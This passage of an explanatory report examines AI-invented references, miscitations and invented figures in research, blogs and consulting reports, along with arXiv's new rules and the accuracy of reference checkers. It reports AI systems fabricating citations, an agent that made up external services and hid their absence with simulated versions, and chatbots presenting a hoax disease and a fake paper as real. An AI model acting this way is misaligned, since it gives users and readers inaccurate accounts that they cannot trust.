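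Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, the five models released in 2026 invented 35.3% of their answers, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models, and were right in every detail about twice as often as the average. In Naser's audit, OpenAI's small model improved from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's got worse, from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Both trends also appear with the looser cut-off, but the changes are smaller.

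A model's size seems to matter as well as its age. In the 26-model test, whenever a developer had models of different sizes, the smallest produced the fewest real references. A small new model can therefore do worse than a large older one. A newer model may do better simply because its training text includes more recent papers.

### Why fewer nonexistent references reach print

The rates in these tests are at least 30 times those in published papers, even by Zhao's higher estimate for PubMed Central, mainly because authors still take most references from databases, reference managers and papers they have read. If models invented 35.3% of the references they supplied and nobody checked them, a published rate of 0.27% would mean that authors took only about one reference in 130 from a model. In practice they probably take more, but use search tools and delete some of the fakes. Reviewers and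 editors remove a few more.

Models are also more likely to invent papers in these tests than in everyday use. The tests include small models that few researchers would choose for this task, and they require a complete reference even when the model has no suitable paper to cite. An author who asks the same question can reject the answer or ask again.

A survey written entirely by a model lacks most of this protection, since all its references come from the model and the human author may check none of them. If it has 100 references and the model invents 5% of them, it will cite five works that do not exist. The average for all published papers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable such a survey is.

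Better models have not yet reduced the number of fake references in print. Zhao and colleagues found no levelling off by August 2025, and Topaz's rate was still rising in early 2026, though more slowly. Growing use can outweigh better accuracy. If the share of references that authors take from models triples while the models' error rate halves, the number of nonexistent references still rises by half. Journals also take months to publish, so most model-supplied references in papers from early 2026 probably came from older models used in 2025. Only later counts can measure the effect of models released in 2026.

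## Invented figures, missing sources and misused ones

Checking that cited titles exist does not catch real papers cited for things they never reported, figures that nobody measured, or claims with no reference at all. Zhao and colleagues call nonexistent titles the most detectable form of the problem and think that miscitations are more common. Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that the references Topaz's team counted are the "tip of the iceberg". The evidence suggests that the uncounted part is much larger, but a good deal of it predates language models.

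### How a figure goes wrong

In this made-up example, a paper by Marsh and Odede (2025) tests "cache folding", a way to reduce the memory a language model needs while it answers a request. With long documents as input, the technique cut memory use per request by 43%. Marsh and Odede did not measure the cost of inference (running a trained model). Four other texts then mention the result.

| Text | Wording | Fault |
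|---|---|---|
| AI-written survey | "Cache folding makes inference 43% more efficient (Marsh and Odede, 2025)." | Miscitation: the paper measured memory, and only with long documents. |
| Newsletter | "Cache folding makes models 43% cheaper to run", with a link to the survey | Miscitation: the survey does not mention cost and did no experiment. |
| First blog | "Cache folding cuts inference cost by 43%." | Claim with no source, and an invented figure: nobody measured cost. |
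| Second blog, whose author asked a model for a reference | "Cache folding cuts inference cost by 43% (Marsh and Odede, 2025)." | Miscitation: the paper contains the number 43%, but not for cost. |

A lookup would confirm that the references in the survey, the newsletter and the second blog exist, and a search of the paper for "43%" would find it. The first blog's sentence is the only one a program might flag, because it gives a number without a reference. The second blog adds a reference, which removes that warning sign.

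The mistake is tempting because the cost per request would also fall by 43% if memory were the only limit on how many requests a chip can handle at once. If the chip's speed is the limit, the cost might not fall at all.

*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts miscitations into five types, and this chain contains at least three of them. The survey misrepresents what the paper measured and applies the result outside the conditions of the test, and the newsletter cites a review as if it were an experiment. *BibAgent* also includes 6,350 miscitations across 254 fields, but a language model wrote them as test cases for tools that check citations, so they don't show how common each type is.

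### How often people miscite

Rates of inaccurate citation in human writing come from audits in which readers compare a citing sentence with its source. Li and colleagues cite one audit that found 39% of sampled biomedical citations inaccurate, and others that found rates between 10% and 25%. Resnik and Hosseini cite a pooled estimate of almost 17%. "Inaccurate" can mean anything from a missing qualifier to a reversed finding.

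Even the lowest of these miscitation rates is far higher than the rate of nonexistent references, which Zhao and colleagues put at 0.27% for PubMed Central in August 2025. A miscitation rate of 10% would be 37 times as high. But the audits that Li and colleagues cite appeared between 1985 and 2024 and mostly describe what authors did without AI, so they cannot show whether miscitation has become more common since ChatGPT.

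A rise in miscitations would also be hard to detect, because they were already common and someone has to read the source to find each one. Nonexistent references were so rare before 2023 that a small increase stands out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miscitation rate from 17% to 18%, researchers would need to check about 23,000 citations from before ChatGPT and as many from after it. Yet a rise of that size would add nearly four times as many faulty citations as there are nonexistent references.

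### How often research assistants miscite

Researchers have directly tested AI systems that search the web and write cited reports. The largest recent test is *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PwC. They gave 14 models a search tool and drew on 130 research questions.

1. The model searched the web and wrote a report with links to its sources.
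2. A program paired each sentence with the link cited for it. A link at the end of a passage also counted for the uncited sentences before it.
3. The program opened each link.
4. A second model, acting as judge, decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
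| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
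| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The table leaves out three open models, which produced a usable cited report for at most 40% of the questions. For the other 11 models, nearly every link worked and most pages were on topic, but between 23% and 61% of the claims failed the last check. So a reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject still knows little about whether the claim is sound.

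These failures include more than false claims and clear miscitations, because the judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain. Under the rule for uncited sentences, a model's own comment can also count against the next link. The topic check used only the 5,000 characters of each page, and if the fact check did the same, a figure further down would count as missing. All of this lowers the scores. The team calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, which is few for a test of this size.

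Other tests give higher scores. Besides the test with scores of 78% to 94%, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a system whose citations were about 85% accurate and complete. The system's remaining errors came mostly from inaccurate paraphrase and connections the sources did not support, like the step from memory to cost in the example. In another test, based on 100 tasks from real use of the search assistant Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

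Between 6% and 61% of these assistants' claims were unsupported, depending on the test, while the audits of human authors found 10% to 39% of citations inaccurate. These ranges overlap, and the tests applied different standards to different kinds of text, so they do not establish that assistants miscite more often than people. The tests do show that miscitation is the more common fault in AI-written reports too. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, even the model with the best-supported claims had many more unsupported claims than broken links.

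When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. The team suspects that a model with more material to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong page. Newer models have replaced all those tested and may do better, but any model that writes a survey will need to use many sources.

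A citation can also be accurate and still not belong in a survey. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compared literature searches by a human expert with those of three AI tools from mid-2025. Of all the papers that the expert or a given tool found, 6% to 31% were irrelevant papers from the tool, and only 2% to 5% were found by both. The tools also found some relevant papers that the expert had missed.

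### Where the errors enter

Many AI research assistants divide the work among several agents, each a model with its own task. In Nvidia's AI-Q, for example, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. To find where a message changes, they checked each agent's sentences only against the text that agent had received.

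The team tested three open systems on 20 research questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. For each sentence, a judge model looked for every passage in the agent's input that supported it. The sentence counted as a hallucination if those passages did not fully support it. Otherwise, the judge checked whether the passages had citations and whether the sentence kept them.

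Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of their sentences. For the other agents, the rate ranged from 17% to 93%. When AI-Q's searcher extracted passages from a single page, 3.8% of the passages were faulty, but when it summarised all the pages that a search returned, 62.0% of its sentences were. This comparison is not quite fair, because copying a passage leaves fewer ways to go wrong than writing a summary. But the searcher in another system, MS-Agent, summarised one document at a time and made mistakes in only 0.9% of its sentences.

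"Mistakes" here include true sentences that have lost their citation. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose with the orchestrator, and about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, so roughly a quarter of the report's errors were claims that the orchestrator added or changed without support. Most of the rest were claims with missing or incomplete references. The judge agreed exactly with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

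### Figures that no measurement produced

An invented figure is harder to prove than a miscitation, because the measurement may exist somewhere nobody has looked. Hirsch and colleagues use a complete record of what each agent read, so they can show that nothing in the record supports a sentence, although the model may still have recalled a true fact from its training. Neither they nor Onweller and colleagues count numbers separately from other claims, so neither study gives a rate for invented figures.

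When a paper reports its authors' own experiments, a program can compare each number with the experiment's output, but the wording around a correct number can still be wrong. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a group of AI agents that write and check papers, tested whether AI auditors could catch such errors by planting some in a paper without changing any numbers. Some altered sentences extended a result on one dataset to two, and one reported a comparison with other methods that nobody had run. The auditors found every planted error in all three repetitions and raised two false alarms on untouched claims. This shows that an auditor with access to the evidence can find such errors, but not how often AI-written papers contain them, because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

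A survey or blog post has no output files to check its figures against, because its author measured nothing. A checker has to trace each figure back through other people's texts, as in the 43% example, and may reach a page that gives no source.

### Tutorials and company blogs

An error in a tutorial can be easier to notice than one in a survey, because the reader tries out the code. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026), the study of 1,154 developer posts, quotes a developer who had found documentation and tutorials that left out key information or were "using a class that doesn't exist". A class is a named building block of a program, and code that uses a nonexistent one normally fails with an error message. The reader loses time but learns that something is wrong, whereas an invented figure produces no error message.

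In another post, a developer described an AI agent that made up external services and then wrote simulated versions of them. The parts fitted together, which hid that the services did not exist.

Baltes and colleagues collected complaints but did not measure how common the problems are, and all their listed examples of worsening tutorials and documentation come from one Reddit discussion. Someone in that discussion offered a different explanation, that from 2022 software companies had laid off many of the staff who maintained documentation and sample code. Some tutorials may therefore be bad because nobody maintains them, whether or not AI wrote them.

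Two other studies compare how AI systems and people write about technical or commercial subjects. In *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?*, Huo, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared 4,968 technology posts from MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, with 5,211 posts by people on GitHub Discussions, a forum for software projects. The agents' posts had fewer code samples, fewer details of the software and hardware involved, fewer descriptions of failures and how to reproduce them, and fewer hedges such as "might" or "I think".

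A reader needs those details to test a technical claim, so their absence matters even if the claim is true. But the two sites serve different purposes. People often write on GitHub Discussions to get help with something that has broken, so they describe the failure. An agent on MoltBook may have no broken program to describe. A comparison of tutorials on the same subject could give a different result.

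*SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) makes a closer comparison for company blogs. Madler, who works for the company Sitefire, collected 2,250 posts that 268 businesses had published before ChatGPT. A model turned each post into a brief, and five models each wrote a new post from it, which gave 11,250 AI versions. A model then scored every post on 203 features, 176 of which concern structure, meaning which points a post makes, in what order, with what evidence and in whose voice.

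A classifier that used only the structural features told AI posts from human ones with a score of 97.0 out of 100 on companies it had not seen. The score fell only to 96.1 when the models reworded their own posts. The AI posts were tidy and often included sentences announcing what came next. All five models tended to use the same common structures, while people more often arranged their posts in unusual ways. The human posts were written before 2023 and no one had edited the AI posts, so the difference may be smaller on today's blogs.

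Madler's test measures a post's structure, which can be tidy or odd whether or not the post is accurate. None of these three studies checks whether the numbers in a post are correct, so they don't show how common invented figures are on technical blogs. They do suggest that clear order, a confident tone and the other usual signs of careful writing are poor evidence of first-hand knowledge.

### Reports by firms and governments

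The best-documented case of false claims in an AI-related industry report comes from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which published a report on customer service and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) in October 2025. In June 2026, GPTZero concluded in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that only five of the report's 45 references accurately identified a real source. Another 28 seemed to point to real pages but had wrong titles or other errors, and 12 were too vague to trace.

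GPTZero also compared the claims with their likely sources. Sorting its verdicts by the quality of the reference gives this result:

| Reference | Source supports the claim | Supports it partly | Does not support it | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Fourteen of the 33 sources that GPTZero could judge did not support the claims they were cited for. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 faulty ones. Five references are too few to show a pattern, but someone checking only the reference list would have passed some unsupported claims and flagged some sound ones.

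Most of the unsupported claims were that companies used AI agents, but the companies' pages did not mention agents. According to one case study, a Japanese railway used agents to predict disruptions, but the apparent source, a 2019 press release, did not mention AI. In the likely source for a claim about a Dutch telecoms company, the "agents" were human employees. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI and that the tool supplied them whether or not they existed.

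It can be hard for an outside reader to tell whether a figure is wrong. The KPMG report cites "KPMG research" for its claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI "as their top investment priority". In a KPMG survey from the same month, 71% of executives called AI "a top investment priority". The 55% could be an error, or it could come from a different question, since an executive may have several top priorities but only one that ranks first. Trade publications repeated the 55% figure.

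GPTZero sells a tool for checking references, so it has an interest in finding faults. Because it found this report through an automated search for bad references, the case is not typical of industry reports. But GPTZero's main finding has independent support. Constantin's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (2026) reports that Transport for London, the bank UBS, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service told the Financial Times that KPMG had described their use of AI wrongly. KPMG removed the report. In Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI by Using AI*, a spokesperson said the firm expects staff to check AI content against independent sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that it is unconfirmed how much of the report AI wrote.

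These organisations knew which AI systems they used and had a reason to object. A wrong figure about a technique is less likely to reach someone who knows the correct figure and will complain.

Other organisations have had the same problem as KPMG. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described similar faults in several PwC reports from 2024 to 2026. *KPMG's AI report turns into a demo of AI hallucinations* (Page, 2026) reports that Deloitte gave the Australian government a refund in 2025 after AI-generated content got into a taxpayer-funded report. Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity trends. Zhao and colleagues cite a *Science* article about officials playing down fake citations in a US government report on children's health.

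Most public information about the World Bank and children's health documents concerns their references, because outsiders can check those most easily. The KPMG case shows why a reference list cannot establish whether the rest of a text is sound. Zhao and colleagues expect errors in government and corporate documents to be corrected less often than errors in science, but they did not measure this.

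## Whether errors are caught or passed on

An error in one text can spread when an author copies it, a search engine lists it or a language model learns it. Editors, moderators and checking programs stop some errors. People noticed the best-documented cases because they were strange, so these cases show how errors spread but not how often.

### How a nonexistent paper gets into an index

Citation indexes such as Google Scholar record which papers cite which. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes how they work:

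1. They collect works such as journal articles, conference papers and book chapters.
2. Software extracts the reference list from each work.
3. The software tries to match each reference to a work already in the index.
4. It counts the matches, which gives each work's number of citations.

Google Scholar may fail to match a reference to a real work because the author mistyped it or because the work exists only in print. It often then creates a new entry from the reference, with the label "CITATION" before the title. The entry has no abstract and usually no link, but it has a citation count. Tay's blog posts have such entries because scholars have cited them, and so do some papers that do not exist.

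An author who looks up a doubtful title may therefore find it in Google Scholar with dozens of citations and decide to cite it too. Information Matters, an online magazine, points out that many researchers take a listing there as proof that a paper exists. Tay suspects that several papers have to cite a title before Google Scholar creates an entry. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two other large indexes, seem to list only works they can match. But if their software matches too loosely, it may credit a citation of a nonexistent paper to a real one with a similar title.

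### A paper that its authors never wrote

Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, describes one such case in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026). A manuscript submitted to a journal he helps edit cited him as an author of "Education governance and datafication", a paper he had never written. A web search found the same title listed as a 2022 paper in another journal, *Education and Information Technologies*, with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. Williamson has written with Piattoeva, but not for that journal.

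Tay reports that the paper's Google Scholar entry had 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so Tay thinks people may have created the reference by mixing up real works. Williamson and Piattoeva had published on related topics in 2019 and 2020. But the citing papers came from very poor sources, and Tay warns that their dates may be wrong. A 2019 paper cannot have cited one from 2022, so either it cited a version of the reference with an earlier year or its own date is false.

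Spennemann's study, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, attributes the reference more to language models. Spennemann examined 137 papers connected with it and concluded that models had assembled it from real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Both explanations could be right. In the tests by Naser and by Topaz's team, models seldom invented the same reference twice and rarely repeated fakes already in print, which suggests that people copied this one from each other or from an index. But its title consists of common terms from Williamson's field, so a model could plausibly produce it more than once.

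Search tools do not reliably stop fake citations from being passed on. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it answered that the paper existed and offered a journal page that had cited it as evidence. The paid version sometimes recognised the paper as fake because it found a social media post in which the supposed authors had exposed it. The test was informal, and the answers varied with the wording of the question.

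Editors can pass on such references too. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that the editorial cited an article attributed to John Skrentny, a professor in San Diego, who told the site he had never submitted anything to the journal in question. Another researcher, Brendan Cantwell, also denied writing a paper the editorial credited to him. Many of the editorial's Google Scholar links led to a page saying the article could not be found, so anyone who clicked on them would have had reason to be suspicious.

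### A meaningless phrase that models learned

An error can also spread as a phrase. "Vegetative electron microscopy" means nothing, but it had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a pseudonymous Russian chemist noticed it in a paper in 2022. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found it in several other papers, most with authors from Iran. He also found a possible source, a 1959 article printed in two columns, with "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page would join them.

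*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) describes a second source of the phrase. Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used it in English captions and abstracts. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique. Snoswell and colleagues think that the phrase arose twice by accident and that language models then helped it spread.

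To test this, they had several models continue passages from the original papers. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which came out years later, still reproduced the error. In one example with GPT-3.5, the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the best alternative. The researchers infer from what is known about each model's training data that the models most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl.

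This is good evidence that commercial models learned a published error and kept it over several generations, but weaker evidence that models put the phrase into papers. The first Iranian papers are older than GPT-3, and mistranslation could explain many of the later ones. GPT-3 is also far larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so comparing the two does not date the error precisely. The test passages came from the papers where the phrase first appeared, which probably made it easier to elicit than an ordinary question would.

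Publishers responded to the phrase differently. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024, but for several concerns, including compromised peer review. MDPI changed the phrase in another paper to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended its use in a paper on bacterial cellulose, because the journal's editor-in-chief accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

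A screening program that searches 130 million articles every week now flags the phrase. Removing it from training data is harder. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter for the phrase would also delete the articles that explain the mistake. A filter can also catch only errors that somebody has already found.

### An invented disease

In 2024, Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues planted an error by posting preprints about "bixonimania", a made-up eye condition supposedly caused by computer use. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* notes that they also made up the authors, their institutions and the funders, which included the University of Fellowship of the Ring. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the preprints included thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

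Chatbots, including ChatGPT, nevertheless described the disease to users as real. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the preprints as legitimate sources. Their paper appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted it after the hoax became known. The researchers probably had not read the preprints, since any reader would have seen the jokes.

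Because the researchers invented the word, every mention of the disease must come from their work, which makes the error much easier to trace than in the other two cases. The experiment does not show whether the chatbots learned about the disease in training or found it through search. The hoax was also easier to pass on because no existing page contradicted it.

### arXiv's new rules

arXiv has tightened its rules at least four times since October 2025. Its volunteer moderators check only whether each submission is scholarly and of interest to its field.

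**Reviews and position papers.** *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice on arXiv's blog, announced the first change. Authors in computer science can now post a review or position paper only after a journal or conference has accepted it through peer review. Some later reports overstated this as a ban. According to 404 Media, arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. Moderators used to accept such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library.

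arXiv's argument is that language models have made papers without new results especially quick to write. According to The Decoder, arXiv complained that many of the reviews were little more than an "annotated bibliography", whereas reviews had once been rare and good. A volunteer cannot judge a long survey quickly, so it makes sense to leave that to referees and let moderators concentrate on new research.

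Elazar and Antoniak's counts suggest that the rule saves moderators little work. Referees also miss most nonexistent references, so acceptance by a journal does not guarantee that a paper's references exist. And peer review takes months, by which time a survey of a fast-moving topic may be out of date.

Authors can also post elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the change by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to post their reviews there and get a permanent identifier immediately. The rule moves some surveys to other sites, where readers and web crawlers can still find them. Authors whose universities offer no such service have fewer options.

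**Endorsement.** In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Gault (2026) reports that an academic email address had been enough before. An endorser who knows the author can judge more than an email address shows, and endorsements are harder to obtain in bulk. But newcomers without contacts in the field now face a barrier even if their work is good. Hahnel raises this objection to gatekeeping in general.

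In May 2026, arXiv announced that it would suspend authors for a year if they submitted unchecked model output. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson (CERN Courier, 2026). Examples are references to papers that do not exist and comments that a model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Blizine adds that after the suspension, every later paper by the author must be peer-reviewed before arXiv will post it. Blizine bases this on posts by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, and had not yet received confirmation from arXiv's leadership.

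The case for suspension is that authors are responsible for everything in their papers, however they produced it, and that checking whether a cited paper exists takes little effort. A severe penalty might also deter people whom moderators would never catch. The high threshold protects authors who make ordinary mistakes in their references.

A leftover instruction from a chatbot leaves little doubt that the text came from one, but a nonexistent reference can have other origins. Bienz and colleagues say that nobody can prove a model invented a particular reference, since an author may have found it in Google Scholar. That author was careless, but did not necessarily use a model. arXiv's policy makes each co-author responsible for the whole paper, so a strict reading could also punish people who did not write the reference list. The penalty also does little about miscitations and invented figures,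 which rarely leave this kind of evidence.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each person submit at most two papers per calendar month. A 2024 limit of three active submissions at a time also remains in force. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people far above it. Boboris calls the monthly cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

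| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions to arXiv doubled over eight years, then doubled again in two. Growth was fastest in the artificial intelligence category, where submissions rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, according to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support requests related to September's papers.

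Dietterich told Gault that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Other authors' papers can then wait for days or weeks. Besides model-written papers, arXiv complains of "salami papers", which are single studies sliced into several papers. A cap directly discourages slicing, because each slice uses up part of the allowance. Rejected papers also count toward the cap, since a moderator has to read them either way.

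Avasthi objects that the old practical limit no longer makes sense. A scientist with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now go from a question to a result in days, and the work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. On this view, arXiv is holding back good work to preserve a moderation system that can't keep up. A cap also doesn't distinguish a careful author who submits three papers in a month from a careless one who submits thirty.

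The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can get around it by taking turns submitting, but someone who writes alone cannot.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv reached another record in October. They rose 4.4% over September, compared with average monthly growth of about 2.8% over the previous two years. The rise suggests that authors who submit more than two papers a month were not the main source of the growth, or that they found other people to submit for them. It does not prove that the cap failed, because submissions vary from month to month and might have been higher without it. The cap could also still succeed on arXiv's own terms if moderators now spend less time on a few prolific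 authors, but the submission total does not measure this.

### Rules at conferences and journals

Many conferences and journals require authors to disclose their use of AI. Bienz and colleagues tested how well this works at four high-performance computing conferences that had such a rule in 2025, checking every paper from 2021 and 2025. The 2021 papers contained no nonexistent or substantially retitled references, but 13 of the 353 papers from 2025 contained 38 in total. At one conference, nearly 6% of papers had at least one. In another count, which overlaps with this one, 46 references had most of their authors wrong.

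None of the papers disclosed that a model had written any references. In one, a genuine reference had a web address ending in a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links, but the authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar. A Google Scholar search found nearly 17,000 articles with such links. The links show that authors use chatbots to find sources more often than readers of their disclosures might think. They do not prove a breach of the rules, because an author may use a chatbot to find a paper and then read it.

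A March 2026 study in *PNAS* similarly found that journals' AI policies had not curbed AI-assisted writing. This is less worrying if most of the assistance is with English, since the policies mainly need to prevent unchecked content. But journals can't assume that a paper without a disclosure was written without AI.

Some conferences now check references. The Association for Computational Linguistics has issued a statement on rejecting papers without review if they cite nonexistent references, according to the reference list in Badalova and Mayr. Bienz and colleagues suggest that conferences also ask authors for a copy or permanent identifier of any source that is hard to find. This would shift the work to the authors, who are supposed to have read the source. However, a chair needs to be sure that a reference is fake before rejecting a paper because of it, and checking programs cannot yet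 provide that certainty.

### How a reference checker works

Bienz and colleagues wrote a checker that uses no AI, partly because conferences often forbid reviewers to use it. It works as follows:

1. The program converts the PDF file of a paper to plain text.
2. It finds the last occurrence of the word "references" or "bibliography" and takes the text from there to the appendix or the end.
3. It splits this text into separate references at the numbers in square brackets.
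4. It compares each reference with 12 common formats to work out which part is the title, which the authors and which the journal or conference.
5. It searches six sources, including arXiv, Crossref and OpenAlex, for a matching publication.
6. It lists every reference without a perfect match, next to the closest one it found, for a person to check.

The program compares titles by their Levenshtein distance, the number of single letters one must add, delete or change to turn one title into the other. "Sparse Routing for Small Translation Model" differs by one letter from the title of the made-up paper "Sparse Routing for Small Translation Models", so the program flags it, though a looser checker might accept it as a match. Strict matching catches small alterations but also flags harmless typing errors and earlier versions of preprints.

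To check a flagged reference, a person first searches the web for it and, if that fails, looks up the cited pages in the cited volume. If each paper had five to ten such references, checking arXiv's submissions from September 2026 would take 200,000 to 400,000 of these searches, far more than its volunteers could do.

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr compared five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked all the references by hand and found problems in 33, such as wrong titles, wrong authors and identifiers that led nowhere.

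| Checker | Bad references missed (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

The checkers that missed the fewest bad references wrongly flagged about half of the real ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the bad references. HalRef did poorly on both measures, perhaps partly because it was built for papers in one conference's format.

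Most of the causes Badalova and Mayr list are mundane. The programs misread PDF files, the databases lack some real publications, and some tools need extra components that are difficult to set up. İlter's withdrawn claim about phantom citations in surveys came from the same kind of misreading. The test is small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from a single document, so the checkers could rank differently on other papers. A larger test would probably still produce false alarms.

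None of the five tools reads the cited work, so they cannot detect miscitations.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a much better checker would mostly raise false alarms, because nonexistent references are rare. Suppose that one reference in 400 doesn't exist, which is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central, and that a checker catches all of these but also flags 1% of the real ones. In 10,000 references, it would flag all 25 nonexistent ones and about 100 real ones, so only 20% of its flags would be correct.

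In general, if p is the share of references that are bad, d the share of those that the checker catches and f the share of real references that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

RefChecker caught 97% of the bad references in the July test but wrongly flagged 51% of the real ones. Nearly half of its flags were correct, because almost a third of the references in the test were bad. If one reference in 400 is bad, only about one flag in 210 would be correct at the same error rates. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.25% before half of the flags were correct. A checker's success in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on ordinary papers.

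False alarms are a bigger problem for whole papers than for single references. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of real references has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one in a paper with 50 real references. A journal that rejected every flagged paper would turn away a large share of honest authors.

A checker's flags are more reliable where fake references are common. If a model wrote a survey and invented 5% of its references, the same checker's flags would be correct 84% of the time. Several flags in one paper are also much stronger evidence of fabrication than a single flag, as Sakai and colleagues found when they checked conference papers by hand. An editor could examine the papers with the most flags first.

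A second check can reduce false flags. If two programs each wrongly flagged 1% of real references, and their errors were independent, both would flag only about one real reference in 10,000. But checkers tend to use the same databases, so a real paper missing from those databases may fail both checks. Having a person look in the journal volume itself is a more independent check.

Developers can also prevent the error. Tay describes a design for search tools that draw on a fixed collection of papers. The database gives each passage a code, and the model writes only that code where a reference should go. An ordinary program then confirms that the code belongs to a passage the search returned and replaces it with the stored reference. Since the model never writes a title or an author's name, it cannot invent one. But it may still attach a real code to a claim that the passage does not support.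 The design is also hard to apply to the open web, which has no fixed collection of verified works.

### Whether readers trust papers less

Many researchers expect these errors to damage trust in scientific papers. Bienz and colleagues argue that a reader who finds one nonexistent reference has to wonder what else the authors did not check, and that this can hurt the reputation of co-authors who knew nothing about it. Their prediction is reasonable, but they did not ask any readers. Dolezal's team surveyed Americans about false information on the internet in general, and asked what they had noticed but not whether they now rely less on research.

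People's behavior is somewhat better evidence than commentators' predictions, but it is mixed. Researchers trusted and cited the bixonimania preprints, apparently without reading them, long after fake references were a well-known problem. arXiv, however, has become more suspicious and no longer accepts an academic email address as sufficient evidence that a new author is serious. Kusumegi and colleagues expected editors to rely more on authors' institutions, but arXiv now also requires a person to vouch for the author.

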